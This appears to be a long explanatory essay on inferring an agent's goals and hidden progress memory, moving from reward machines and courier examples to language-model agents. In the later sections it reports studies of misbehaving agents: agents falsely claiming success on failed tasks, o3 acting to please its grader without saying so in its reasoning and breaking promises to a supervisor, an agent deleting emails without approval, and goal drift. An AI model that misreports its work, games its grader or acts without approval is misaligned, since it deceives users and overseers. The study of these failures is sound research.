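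We can interpret the machine as an agent on a three-stage round. Input b is an event that completes a stage, and input a is a test that leaves the stage unchanged, such as stopping a courier to see which way it tries to go.

Every machine in which no two states always behave alike has a homing sequence, which reveals the state the machine ends in, but it may not have a distinguishing sequence, which reveals the state it started in. An input can give the same output in two states and send both to the same next state, after which no test can reveal which of the two the machine was in. Similarly, in the two-room patrol, a visit to either room reveals the current stage but erases the evidence of the previous one. To learn which room was due, the observer has to watch which way the agent turns at the dock before it enters a room.

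So far, the experimenter has known the machine's design. If the design is also uncertain, the experimenter needs an upper limit on the number of states. Suppose someone applies b nine times to a black box, and it behaves like the machine in the table starting from s₁. A ten-state machine could produce the same nine outputs, then output 0 on the tenth input, where the machine in the table would output 1. A longer test would rule out that ten-state machine but not a larger one. Lee and Yannakakis therefore assume that the black box has no more states than its intended design. The limit on nodes in Shehab and colleagues' method has the same purpose.

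With such a limit, a finite test is enough. If the experimenter can reliably return the machine to its starting state, the length of the test grows at most in proportion to pn³, where n is the number of states and p is the number of inputs. Doubling the number of states can therefore make the test about eight times as long. Agents that make mistakes need more testing because no single result is conclusive. If a patrol makes the due turn 95 percent of the time, observing one turn at the dock gives odds of 19 to 1.

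### Choosing which histories to check

*Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* extends test selection to staged agents. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay's earlier method required the event label for each position. The new method adds variables for these labels to the SAT problem, so the solver searches for the labels and the machine together. The rule for separating nodes and the bound on history depth stay the same.

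The tests used four-by-four grids where the robot occasionally slips into a neighboring cell. In the warehouse task, the robot alternates between a pickup cell and a drop-off cell and avoids four dangerous cells. Using all histories up to depth 9, the solver found 12 solutions that differed only in names. It gave the pickup, drop-off and dangerous cells their own labels and grouped all the others together, although its input didn't indicate which cells mattered. For the patrol of four rooms, it found 36 solutions, one for each combination of six ways to rename the nodes and six ways to rename the labels.

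At depth 9, the patrol had about 414 million pairs of histories with different behavior. Each pair is a possible constraint, but most are redundant. Shehab and colleagues gave the solver a random sample of 5,000 pairs for each of the 16 final cells, at most 80,000 in total, and it still found the right machine.

The active version avoids generating most of these pairs. It starts with every history up to a smaller depth, which leaves many candidate machines. It then looks for two longer histories that end in the same cell and that some candidates put at the same node and others put at different nodes. A pair's score is the size of the smaller group of candidates, so the best pair splits them most evenly. The observer then checks what the agent does after each of the two histories.

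The two-room patrol shows why an even split may not halve the list. Suppose the agent can now wait at the dock, and the candidates are the two machines that fitted its earlier behavior. In the "visits" machine, only visits to rooms change which room is due, while in the "steps" machine, every step at the dock changes it. The "steps" machine puts the histories "dock, dock" and "dock, left, dock" at the same node, but the "visits" machine separates them. The agent turns left 95 percent of the time after waiting and 5 percent after visiting the left room, so the observer can eliminate the "steps" machine.

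The candidates also differ on "dock" and "dock, dock", but the agent acts the same way after both. The method adds a constraint only when a query reveals a difference in the agent's actions, so this query removes no candidates.

| Patrol of four rooms | All histories | Chosen queries |
|---|---|---|
| Greatest depth | 9 | 13 |
| Histories stored | 382,000 | 10,300 |
| Pairs with different behavior | 414 million | 0.29 million |
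| Memory for those pairs | 24.8 GB | 0.15 GB |
| Average running time | 7,186 seconds | 3,545 seconds |

For the patrol, all histories up to depth 6 left 1,152 candidates, which five perfect halvings would reduce to the 36 correct ones. The algorithm could check 250 pairs at each further depth. By depth 13, it reached the correct set in 96.6 percent of 30 trials when it scored pairs on a sample of 200 candidates, and in 83.3 percent when it used 100. With randomly chosen pairs, an average of 378 candidates remained.

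The warehouse task started at depth 3 with more than 150,000 candidates, of which Shehab and colleagues kept 10,000. With a sample of 100, all 15 trials reached the correct set by depth 12. With a sample of 50, the algorithm took until depth 18. Random pairs produced no useful constraints even at depth 20.

In the patrol task, the chosen queries supplied at most 1,750 of the 0.29 million constraints (250 pairs for each of seven depths). The exhaustive first stage supplied the rest and took about two-thirds of the running time. The savings come mainly from being able to stop that stage at depth 6.

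These queries also require unusual access to the agent, because the observer has to find out its exact action probabilities after any history the observer chooses. The observer may be able to replay any possible history with a program, but would have to wait for a mouse to take a particular route several times, or close off the alternatives. A recovered machine still doesn't show whether its nodes are stages of one goal or separate goals, a question the planning-ahead test addresses.

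### Asking which steps count

Sometimes the observer can ask a person which steps belong to a task. Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues (2025), in *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models*, study a robot whose user has stated only the final goal. In their example, a tourist asks for a route to an art museum. The tourist expects to cross a river and pass through the city center, and doesn't mention either because they seem unavoidable, but the robot knows about the metro, which could bypass them.

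The method looks for bottleneck states, which every route to the goal passes through in the person's model of the world. The robot doesn't know that model exactly, so it collects the bottlenecks from every model it considers possible. It then works out which of them it can visit on the way to the goal. To do this, it adds a simple progress memory to the state, with one bit for each candidate bottleneck that records whether the robot has visited it.

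If the robot can visit all the candidates in one trip, it doesn't need to ask anything. Otherwise it first asks about the places it can't reach, because Tulli and colleagues show that postponing those questions never reduces the number of questions it has to ask. It stops asking when it can visit every remaining candidate, or when it learns that the person wants something impossible.

In simulations on four-by-four grids, the robot needed 2.0 to 3.3 questions on average, compared with 3.7 to 4.8 if it asked about every candidate. On eight-by-eight grids, it needed 3.2 instead of 11.6 in three of the four environments. In the fourth, which had few bottlenecks, it needed just as many questions either way.

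The simulated users always answered correctly. Real users would have to recognize a subgoal when asked about it, even if they hadn't thought to list it, and Tulli and colleagues had not yet tested this with people. The method can also miss a step that the person knew was avoidable but forgot to mention. The answers show which places matter but not their order, and one bit per place can't represent a required second visit, the same limitation Memarian and colleagues found in their aerial-vehicle task.

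### Comparing practical interventions

Suppose an observer stops the robot courier on its way to the office and finds mail in its mail compartment. The observer still doesn't know whether collecting the mail was a stage of the robot's task. The table gives four explanations and what each predicts if the robot notices every change and makes no mistakes. "Reset" means the robot is back at its dock with coffee, no mail and its original memory.

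| Explanation | After a reset | If someone removes the mail | If someone offers more mail | If someone moves it to the mail room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It only delivers coffee, and a colleague loaded the mail | Goes to the office | Goes to the office | Ignores it | Leaves |
| It has to collect mail, then deliver coffee | Goes to the mail room | Goes back for mail | Ignores it | Leaves |
| It wanted mail, then changed its mind | Goes to the mail room | Goes to the office | Ignores it | Leaves |
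| It likes collecting mail, however much it has | Goes to the mail room | Goes to the office | Takes it | Collects more |

No single intervention separates all four, but a reset, a removal and an offer together do.

Watching the robot from the start would have shown whether it collected the mail itself, with no need to disturb it or guess about its earlier progress. Even then, a robot that collects mail and then heads for the office may be following a staged plan, may have changed its mind, or may be resuming an interrupted round.

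Resets let the observer see the start as often as necessary, which is especially useful for telling a staged goal from random behavior. The two-room patrol should turn left after about 95 percent of resets, while an agent that moves at random would turn left after half. The chance of at least nine left turns in ten resets is 91 percent for the patrol and 1 percent for the random agent.

Lee and Yannakakis warn that a reset may be unreliable. Carrying a robot back to its dock resets its position but not necessarily its memory. Erasing the memory can remove too much, since the robot may lose its map along with its record of the mail. If it then wanders, the observer may wrongly conclude that it has no goal.

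Giving the agent control of the reset can reveal how it values its present situation. In Shehab and colleagues' block-stacking task, the robot moves blocks at random after both success and permanent failure. If it had a restart button and understood what the button did, it would press it after failure, when it has nothing to lose. After success, it would leave the button alone if it was still earning a reward of 1 at every step. But if it had received a single reward for finishing, it would press the button after success too, to earn the reward again.

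Undoing a step tests whether the agent needs the result. If the robot goes back for the missing mail, it probably isn't just delivering coffee, but if it continues to the office, it may not have noticed the loss. Suppose the observer initially considers "only coffee" and "mail, then coffee" equally likely, and the robot has a 50 percent chance of noticing. The earlier formula for unseen progress applies, with the chance of not noticing in place of the chance of earlier progress. Further steps toward the office can therefore never push the odds of "mail, then coffee" below 1 to 2, but three steps back toward the mail room would raise them to 365 to 1.

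Even a robot that notices its mail is missing may keep going if its task only required it to sign for the mail. It may also turn back for a new reason, such as reporting a theft. Undoing a step can rule out a random change of goal, but it can't rule out a model in which the robot's goal depends on whether it has mail, because that robot would also go back.

Giving an agent a chance to repeat a step can help separate a subgoal it needs once from something it wants repeatedly, though either response is ambiguous. If a robot that already has mail takes more, it may like mail, may have forgotten that it has some, or may be picking up a spare because doing so takes no extra effort. If it refuses, it may have finished that stage, may never have wanted mail, or may have a full compartment.

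Ideally, moving the agent changes its position but not its progress, so the observer can see what it does at the same stage of the task from several places. This distinguishes an agent heading for the office from one following a habitual series of turns. However, the agent may not realize it has been moved, and may set off in the wrong direction as a result. Moving it can also accidentally change its progress. If someone carries the patrolling agent through the left room, it may count that as a visit and head for the right room next.

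The most direct method is to ask the agent, if it can answer. Lee and Yannakakis describe a similar feature in some machines, a status message that reports the current state. If the message might be faulty, they apply it twice in a row to check that it works and leaves the state unchanged. Asking a courier "Do you have the parcel?" twice could likewise reveal that the question itself had an effect, perhaps by prompting the courier to check the bag. Asking twice would not expose a courier who gives the same false answer both times. A courier who mistakenly believes the parcel is in the bag will still ride to the clinic, so an honest answer can be wrong about what happened and still predict what the courier will do next.

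## What changes when the observed agent is a language model with memory?

*Context Compaction Theory* (2026) describes a language-model agent as an application that repeatedly calls a language model and carries out the actions the model requests. Such an agent keeps much of its progress memory as text, which an evaluator can often read and rewrite. The evaluator can also copy the agent mid-task, question the copy and discard it, so the questions can't influence the original as they might influence a courier.

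### Where the agent keeps its record

The model itself retains nothing about the task between calls. Each call includes a text called the context, which usually contains the user's request, the model's earlier messages and reasoning, and the results of its actions. In a short task, the context can hold the whole record of progress.

The agent can also write notes and files. *PABU* (2026) presents a design in which the agent keeps a written description of its current stage until it completes that stage. The list of completed stages then summarizes the run. Unfinished work on a disk also records progress, because the agent can look at it to see how far it has got.

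When the text of a long task nears the context's maximum length, the software usually has the model summarize its work and replaces the older text with the summary. This is called compaction. *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces the instruction that OpenAI's coding agent Codex gives the model, which is to write "a handoff summary for another LLM that will resume the task", including current progress and what remains to be done.

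Finally, the model computes internal numbers, called activations, as it reads and writes. An evaluator who has the model and the exact context can compute them again, so they aren't a memory separate from the text. But they may contain an interpretation of the text, such as "the third step is finished", that the model never writes down.

Access to these records differs between products. The table shows a typical arrangement.

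| Record | User | Outside evaluator | Developer that hosts the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages and results of actions | Usually | Yes | Yes |
| Reasoning text | Often only a summary | In full if the model is public, otherwise often a summary | Yes |
| Notes and files | If the product displays them or they are on the user's computer | Yes, if the evaluator runs the test environment | The parts that enter the context |
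| Summaries that replace older text | Sometimes | Yes, if the evaluator runs the agent's software | Yes |
| Activations | No | Only if the model is public | Yes |

### Is anything hidden if the context is the memory?

A language-model agent may seem to have no hidden progress memory, because the model's next action depends only on its context and on chance. If so, an observer can treat the context as the state.

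That is correct for an observer who has the complete context. But the context grows with every step, so the agent never returns to the same state, and the observer can't compare its choices in one state on different occasions. The observer still has to decide which parts of the text record progress and which make no difference. This amounts to finding the nodes of a reward machine.

Most observers also have less than the complete context. A user who sees only a summary of the model's reasoning may miss the sentence in which the model decided that a step was finished. An observer who has the full history can also be misled, because the agent may no longer have all of it. *Context Compaction Theory* points out that information a compaction discards does not reach the model in later steps.

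Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues measured what agents lose when their context is summarized, in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026). In one test, agents had to rebuild a program under three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. On average, the first summary left out about one of the three rules, and the tenth left out about two. The agents could recover their progress by reading their own files, but the rules existed only in the context. In records of real users working with coding agents, summaries dropped instructions about how to work, or what not to do, about six times more often than descriptions of what to build.

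In an example from *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), a summary dropped a user's condition and described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails. When the user asked the agent to continue, it deleted ten emails without approval. An observer who had read the original conversation might conclude that the agent didn't care about the user's approval, although the condition was no longer in its memory.

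Even a complete and accurate record of progress may not control what the agent does. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) simulated projects in which a user requests steps out of order, cancels some and mentions others that are already finished. They kept the task and the model fixed and varied how information about progress reached the agent. The large open model Qwen3-235B handled 38 percent of projects without error when it had only the conversation, and 55 percent when it also received an accurate checklist at every turn. It reached 98 percent when software blocked any action that contradicted the record. The model didn't reason before each reply in these tests, and reasoning narrowed the gaps.

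In one of these projects, the user mentioned a finished step again without asking the agent to redo it. The agent acknowledged that the checklist marked the step as done, then repeated it. An observer who trusted the checklist would infer that the agent wanted the result twice.

The reasoning text can also lag behind the decision. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) interrupted a model's reasoning at many points and made it choose a move in a grid world. Its preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through the text. For 753 decisions, the researchers could also identify where the model committed to a move in the text. In 99.87 percent of these decisions, the preferred move had stopped changing before that point, typically 523 tokens earlier (a token is a word or part of one).

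That shows the text is late, not that it is false or incomplete. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They looked for models that try to please their grader, the automated process that scores their output. Two versions of OpenAI's o3 model reasoned openly about the grader in 30 to 32 percent of test runs, but took an action aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 percent. So in at least 7 percent of runs, the model took such an action without mentioning the grader in its reasoning.

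### An agent that stops halfway

Suppose an agent has to refund six customers but stops after three. An evaluator should first check whether it ran out of time. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) reports that timeouts are common on long computer tasks. If the agent chose to stop, it may think it has finished, it may have lost its notes, or it may not be trying to refund everyone.

| Evidence | Thinks it has finished | Lost its notes | Isn't pursuing the goal |
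|---|---|---|---|
| Its notes just before it stopped | Usually mark all six as refunded | Leave out the other three customers | May correctly list three refunds to make |
| An honest answer to "What is left?" | "Nothing" | "I don't know" | "Three refunds" |
| Its response if someone restores only the original request | Stops again | Checks the accounts and continues | Stops again |
| Its response if someone restores an accurate record of progress | Continues | Continues | Stops again |

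The agent's closing message is poor evidence of whether it completed the task. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, compared agents' claims with the databases they were supposed to change. In simulated customer service, agents claimed success in 45 percent of failed airline tasks and 47 percent of failed retail tasks. They did so in 3 percent of failed telecom tasks, where a simulated user could check the result independently. Among coding agents that reported a status and sometimes admitted failure, 76 percent of failed runs ended with a claim of success.

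These results don't show what the agents believed. An agent that had no interest in the refunds could write "All six refunds are complete" as easily as one that had lost count. Asking another language model to judge the transcript doesn't help much. On the customer-service tasks, none of the judges Advani tested scored above 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, because they took confident closing language as a sign of success. The evaluator should check the accounts instead. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026), which examines how well agents report their own progress, likewise counts a task as successful only if the stored data show that both of its steps ran.

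Some agents have a misleading record that would justify stopping. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026), agents filled in plans one entry at a time, and 1,074 runs ended with the agent declaring it was done. In 393 of those runs, the plan contained a wrong entry that the agent's own records confirmed as set.

In *When May an Agent Stop?*, Liu (2026) started agents from matched pairs of points in the same tasks, one with the work complete and the other with part of it missing. An ordinary controller, the software that decides whether the agent may stop, let the agent stop too early in 40 of 66 unfinished runs. A stricter controller, which required a recorded result for every part of the answer, allowed no early stops, and the agents completed slightly more tasks overall (97 of 132, compared with 92). Many early stops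 can therefore result from how the software checks for completion, even when the agent's goal is the same.

Restoring an accurate record gives the clearest evidence about the goal, but a single run isn't conclusive. Suppose that after its record is corrected, an agent that wants to finish continues 80 percent of the time, and one that isn't pursuing the goal continues 10 percent of the time. If the agent continues, the odds that it had a memory problem rather than a lack of interest go up by a factor of 8. If it stops again, the odds of a lack of interest go up by a factor of 4.5, and if it stops in all of five independent runs from the same saved point, they go up by a factor of more than 1,800. The evaluator should vary the wording of the record between runs, because the agent might misread one version every time.

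### Did studies of models' objectives control for progress?

Researchers have used IRL to recover the objectives that language models learned in training. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) trained two small models to write less toxic text, then tried to infer the reward from the models' output. The inferred rewards predicted human preferences with up to 85 percent accuracy. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) used Bayesian IRL for the same purpose. They model each exchange as a one-step decision, so their method has no stages to track.

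Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, estimated how strongly models weigh honesty against kindness. The models read about someone who had done something like bake a bad cake, then chose one of eight remarks. Progress memory can't confound these three studies, because a single answer doesn't depend on which earlier steps the model has finished. For the same reason, their success is weak evidence about whether IRL would work on an agent halfway through a long task.

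Two studies of grid-world agents included stages. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, showed the agent the entire grid, partly to remove memory as a confound. When the agent needed a key to open a door on the way to its goal, it succeeded every time. When the researchers removed the door, the agent still picked up the useless key in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its mistaken moves were toward the key. An observer who didn't know the door had been removed could easily mistake this attraction for a subgoal.

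Okcu and colleagues applied IRL to a similar task. At each step, they told the agent whether it had the key and gave it no history, so its progress was part of the visible state. Using activations from after the reasoning, their model of the agent's values predicted 45 percent of its moves in situations held back from fitting, compared with 25 percent for guessing among four moves. Both studies controlled for progress memory by making it unnecessary, so neither tested how much a hidden record would distort the inferred goal.

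Evaluations of goal drift test whether agents depart from their assigned goal over longer tasks. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had language models manage a simulated stock portfolio. In one setting, the agent's main goal was to minimize emissions, but it first had to maximize profit until the fund reached a certain value. It had to check the value with a tool and recognize when this first stage was over.

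Three of the four models drifted substantially, and drifted more after longer first stages. But an agent that hadn't noticed the end of the first stage would also keep buying profitable stocks and get the same drift score as one that had adopted profit as its goal. At the end, the researchers asked each agent to state its goal, and the answers generally matched the drift scores. These answers don't distinguish the two explanations, because an agent that thought the first stage was still running could also say that it was maximizing profit.

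Without added pressure to drift, Claude 3.5 Haiku bought almost none of the wrong stocks after the first stage, but after longer first stages it kept more of those it already held. It had evidently noticed that the stage was over, since it had changed what it bought. Keeping the old stocks therefore looks more like neglecting a step than pursuing a new goal.

Arike and colleagues also edited the agents' histories to find the cause of the drift. Replacing the first stage with a single meaningless message of the same length produced little drift in most cases. Replacing the agent's own past replies with random sentences produced more, which suggests that agents tend to continue whatever pattern their history contains. These edits test the effect of the text in general, but they don't vary whether it indicates that the first stage is finished.

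*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models. Under pressure alone, all except the older GPT-4o-mini stayed on the assigned goal for 30 steps, apart from small fluctuations. When they took over from a GPT-4o-mini agent that had already drifted, several continued its drift. In the two-stage version, many of the models that took over invested new money correctly but didn't sell the stocks they had inherited. The history and the portfolio changed together, so the experiment can't show which of the two caused the behavior.

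Some of this drift came from a misunderstanding of the task. GPT-5-mini followed its goal imperfectly until Menon and colleagues stated explicitly that the budget included stocks the model already held. After that, it followed the goal consistently.

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) study mathematically what an observer can predict about an AI's behaviour after its environment changes. They assume that the AI chooses the action with the highest expected utility according to its own model of the world, and that this model correctly predicts the effects of its actions in the environment where the observer watched it.

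In their example, an AI chooses between two treatments, and the observer wants to know what it will choose for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at a level z. With utility Y between 0 and 1, and no other information about the patient, the observer can rule out treatment d* if another treatment d satisfies

E_d[Y | z] · P_d(z) > E_d*[Y | z] · P_d*(z) + 1 − P_d*(z)

P_d(z) is the share of patients who have blood pressure z under treatment d without the drug, and E_d[Y | z] is their average outcome. The left side is calculated with the worst possible outcome for everyone else under d, and the right side with the best possible outcome for everyone else under d*. In the example, 40 percent of patients already have blood pressure z, and the second treatment works for all of them while the first works for half. The left side for the second treatment is 0.4 and the right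 side for the first is 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8, so the observer can't rule out the first. If 80 percent of patients had this blood pressure, the two sides would be 0.8 and 0.6, and the observer could rule out the first treatment.

The theorem assumes that the observer sees every input to the AI's decision, which would include any notes about progress. The limits it sets therefore apply even when no progress is hidden. An observer who can't see the notes has less information, so can't expect to do better.

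### Changing the notes while the world stays the same

An observer can rarely tell from ordinary behavior whether an agent follows its notes or the facts, because the two usually agree. When the agent is software, an evaluator can make them disagree. Pakhomov and colleagues checked that this is practical by saving 200 points partway through planning tasks. From each point, they ran five restored copies and the uninterrupted original with the same scripted actions. All six runs ended in the same state for every save point.

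Suppose an agent is about to upgrade a server, and an evaluator wants to know whether making a backup first is part of the agent's task. The evaluator can vary whether a backup exists and, separately, whether the agent's notes record that it made one. The table shows what three agents would do next if they made no mistakes.

| Backup exists | Notes say it is done | Only has to upgrade | Has to back up first, relies on notes | Has to back up first, checks the server |
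|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Upgrades | Upgrades | Upgrades |
| Yes | No | Upgrades | Backs up | Upgrades |
| No | Yes | Upgrades | Upgrades | Backs up |
| No | No | Upgrades | Backs up | Backs up |

An agent that simply liked making backups would make one in all four cases. The two cases with accurate notes show whether the backup is a subgoal, but only the two with inaccurate notes distinguish an agent that relies on its notes from one that checks for a backup.

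A real agent may rely partly on the note and partly on whether a backup exists. Suppose it makes a backup in 95 percent of runs with neither a backup nor a note, 60 percent with only a note, 50 percent with only a backup, and 5 percent with both. Adding the note lowers the rate by 35 percentage points without a backup and 45 with one, an average of 40. Adding the backup lowers it by an average of 50. The agent therefore uses both sources, and an observer needs to know both to predict what it will do.

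No published study appears to have used this design to infer an agent's goal. Pakhomov and colleagues ran a similar two-by-two experiment in November 2026, but measured how well agents completed their tasks. They stopped an agent just after it changed a database, for example by sending an email in a simulated app. They then kept or undid the change, and independently set the agent's record to show success or failure. Two models continued from these points in 65 kinds of task.

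| Change to the database | Tasks completed if the record reports success | Tasks completed if the record reports failure |
|---|---|---|
| Undone | 28% | 45% |
| Kept | 49% | 38% |

A record of success lowered the completion rate by 17 percentage points when it was false and raised it by 10 when it was true. But the agents didn't rely on the record alone, since they still repeated the request in 53 percent of runs when it was false, compared with 10 percent when it was true.

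The false reports of failure could easily lead an observer to infer the wrong goal. In tasks where the change added an entry to the database, Claude Sonnet 5 added the entry again in 51 percent of runs after a false report of failure, and in 4 percent after a true report of success. Someone who saw only the database would think the agent wanted two entries, when it was probably trying to make sure there was one.

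Only the failure report stated explicitly that no data had changed, so the two reports differed in wording as well as accuracy, and wording can matter a great deal. In a separate experiment on the planning tasks, Pakhomov and colleagues gave agents the correct value for an entry they had filled in wrongly. When a note from the user pointed out the mistake and supplied the value, the agents got 66 percent of the next entries right, compared with 51 percent after a note with no useful content. When the researchers instead rewrote the history so that the agent appeared to have entered the correct value already, accuracy on the next entries fell from 50 to 44 percent. An evaluator who edits an agent's notes therefore also needs a comparison version with an irrelevant edit of the same length in the same place.

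### Changing beliefs instead of notes

In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues used the same logic to distinguish a model that wants to please its grader from one that wants to do what its developers intend. The two behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behavior. The researchers therefore trained two copies of the same model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded completing the task and OpenAI's leadership valued honesty. In the other, these preferences were reversed.

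Both copies then faced a task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A version of o3 from late in a training run without safety training broke the promise 87 percent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded completion, and 9 percent if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. Since both copies started the same task from the beginning, a difference in earlier progress can't explain the gap.

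They changed the beliefs through training because a model might not believe an implausible claim in its context, or might recognize it as a test. Edited notes can have the same problem. If a message reminds an agent of three missing refunds, the agent may continue only because it suspects someone is checking. Correcting the agent's own notes without announcing it is less likely to raise that suspicion. Training has side effects, however. Both sets of documents made the earlier version of o3 break fewer promises, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty in general.

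An evaluator could combine the two methods on the agent that stopped after three refunds. One copy of the agent would learn that the grader checks every account, and another would learn that the grader reads only the closing message. If the agent stopped because its notes wrongly listed all six refunds as complete, both copies should stop at the same point. If it wanted the grader's approval, the first copy should be more likely than the second to check the accounts and make the remaining refunds.

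## Can the progress memory be read from inside the agent?

An evaluator who can record the activations of an agent's neural network can look for progress memory in them as well as in the agent's notes. The usual tool is a probe, a simple model trained to predict a fact, such as "subgoal 1 is done", from the activations.

To build a probe for the robot courier, a researcher would record its network's activations at many moments and label each recording by whether the robot had already collected the mail. They would then fit a classifier to most of the recordings and test it on the rest. A linear probe, the simplest kind, multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and classifies the mail as collected if the total exceeds a threshold.

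High accuracy can be misleading. If the robot has the mail in 90 percent of the recordings, a probe that always answers "yes" is right 90 percent of the time. One way to correct for this is to calculate

recovery = (accuracy − majority) / (1 − majority)

where "majority" is the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. A probe that is right 95 percent of the time would have a recovery of only 0.5 here. A large probe can also work out an answer that the agent never computes. For example, it could deduce from a stored route that the robot must have passed the mail room.

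### Information the agent has and information it uses

Even an accurate probe shows only that the information can be decoded. The robot's network might encode that the mail compartment is full and still choose its route without using that fact. To test whether the network uses it, researchers change the activations and see whether the robot's behavior changes. In activation patching, they copy activations from one run into another, for instance from a robot that has the mail into one that doesn't. If the second robot then heads for the office, the copied activations help control its route. In steering, they add the typical difference between "mail collected" and "mail not collected" activations. Because any large disturbance can change behavior, they compare the effect with that of an equally large change in a random direction.

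*Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) gives a clear example of memory that an agent uses. Its agents have recurrent networks, which carry memory from step to step in a hidden state. They typically took about 250 steps to settle on a solution, but only about 50 when the researchers inserted the hidden state from a run that had already settled. The number stayed at about 50 when the researchers randomized all but the dimensions their analysis had singled out, and returned to about 250 when they randomized the singled-out dimensions instead.

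### Language models in a grid world

Arghal and colleagues tested and probed GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, as it moved through grids toward a goal square. The model made more mistakes in larger and more cluttered grids, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. An agent that takes a wrong turn may have a wrong picture of the grid, so they trained probes to decode what the model represented in each cell. On 11-by-11 grids, a small neural network identified 76 percent of cells correctly, compared with 39 percent for a linear probe.

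They then worked out the best moves on the decoded map, and on average 82.5 percent of the model's moves were optimal on it. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real map, 57.9 percent were optimal on the decoded one, which suggests that many mistakes came from an inaccurate representation of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal. However, about 87 percent of all moves were optimal on the real map, so the decoded map predicted behavior less well overall. Arghal and colleagues think this may be because they reduced each blurred location to a single cell.

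In the patching experiments, copying the activations of a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 runs. Copying all layers at once did change it, but only at the text of the map or just before the answer.

The probe closest to a measure of progress estimated the distance to the goal, with an average error of about three steps. But the model could calculate that distance from the visible map without memory. When the researchers hid parts of the grid, so that remembering would help, GPT-OSS-20B backtracked needlessly and moved toward known dead ends, and its reasoning almost never mentioned past moves. The researchers left partly hidden grids for later work. They also stated the goal in the prompt and used its location to train the probes, so the study tests how well the model pursues a known goal and doesn't test whether an observer could discover the goal without being told.

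Okcu and colleagues studied the same model in a grid with a key and a locked door. Their probe for whether the agent has the key is in effect a probe for whether the first subgoal is done. It was right 100 percent of the time before the model reasoned and 89.5 percent afterward. But the prompt stated whether the agent had the key, so the probe only had to recover a fact the model had just read.

The researchers also measured whether the model acted on what it represented. Their "belief-action gap" for a chosen action a is

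R = max_a′ E[g(a′)] − E[g(a)]

Here g(a) is the value of the state that action a leads to, and E averages over the decoded beliefs about the current state. In a constructed example, the agent goes right, which is worth 2.47, although going up is worth 3.95, so the gap is 1.48. Over 3,194 real decisions, the average gap fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after it, even though the decoded beliefs became less precise.

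The values g come from the researchers' inverse reinforcement learning model, which predicted fewer than half of the moves, so part of the gap may come from errors in g. If g couldn't express an agent's goal, there would be a gap even if the agent acted perfectly on its beliefs. More direct evidence comes from three cases in which the agent walked into a wall but, when asked separately, correctly reported that the way was blocked.

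Changing the model's reasoning text had a much stronger effect than changing its activations. Adding a sentence in favor of its second-choice move switched its preference in 62.5 to 100 percent of cases, depending on how settled the preference was. A neutral sentence switched it in 9.6 percent. Steering the activations toward a chosen move worked in 3.6 percent of cases, the same rate as steering in a random direction. Replacing the activations of the last 12 tokens of reasoning worked in 20.8 percent. Okcu and colleagues caution that the failed activation edits don't show the information is unused. These edits targeted the choice of move, so they didn't test whether switching off "has the key" would send the model back for the key.

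Edits can work better when they target the right parts of a network. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) had the model Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B write programs with two to four subtasks. They found 122 attention heads whose output represents the next subtask. Attention heads are components that bring information from earlier text to the current position. When the researchers copied this output into the model as it wrote a program in another programming language, it wrote the same operation about 87 percent of the time.

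One proposal is that the model repeatedly rereads the task, compares it with the code written so far, and works on what remains, rather than carrying its goal forward from token to token. If so, the model may work out its original progress again from the text after an evaluator edits the activations once.

### Agents that must keep their own record

A better test of hidden progress uses agents that can't observe it directly. In *When Does Reward Teach State?*, Allchin (2026) trained small recurrent networks to steer hidden automata. At each step, a symbol moves the automaton to its next state. The agent chooses the symbol about half the time, and the rest of the time it is random. The agent sees every symbol but never the state, and it earns a reward of 1 if the automaton finishes in one of certain "accepting" states. Because the symbols fully determine the state, the agent has to keep track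 of progress but doesn't have to guess about the world.

In the simplest task, the agent succeeds if the sequence contains an even number of 1s. An agent that knows the count always succeeds when it controls the last symbol, which happens half the time, and otherwise succeeds half the time. The best possible success rate is therefore 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Allchin scores every agent as a share of the best possible result, so random play, which succeeds half the time, scores 67 percent.

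The study measures knowledge of the state separately, with a linear probe. Allchin also checked that the same kind of network could learn the state when given the correct labels, so a failed probe doesn't simply mean the network was too small. The table shows results for 153 randomly generated automata. "Recovered" means a recovery of at least 0.5, and "high reward" means at least 85 percent of the best possible reward.

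| Type of automaton | Total | State not recovered | State recovered, low reward | State recovered, high reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No symbol merges states | 103 | 86 | 8 | 9 |
| Some symbol merges states | 50 | 20 | 13 | 17 |

The two-room patrol merges states, but the task of alternately collecting and dropping off parcels at one depot does not. If a courier with the depot task loses count once, later visits don't correct the mistake. Allchin's agents rarely learned the state in tasks of this type. (Allchin chose the mix of automata, so the totals don't show how common each outcome is in general.)

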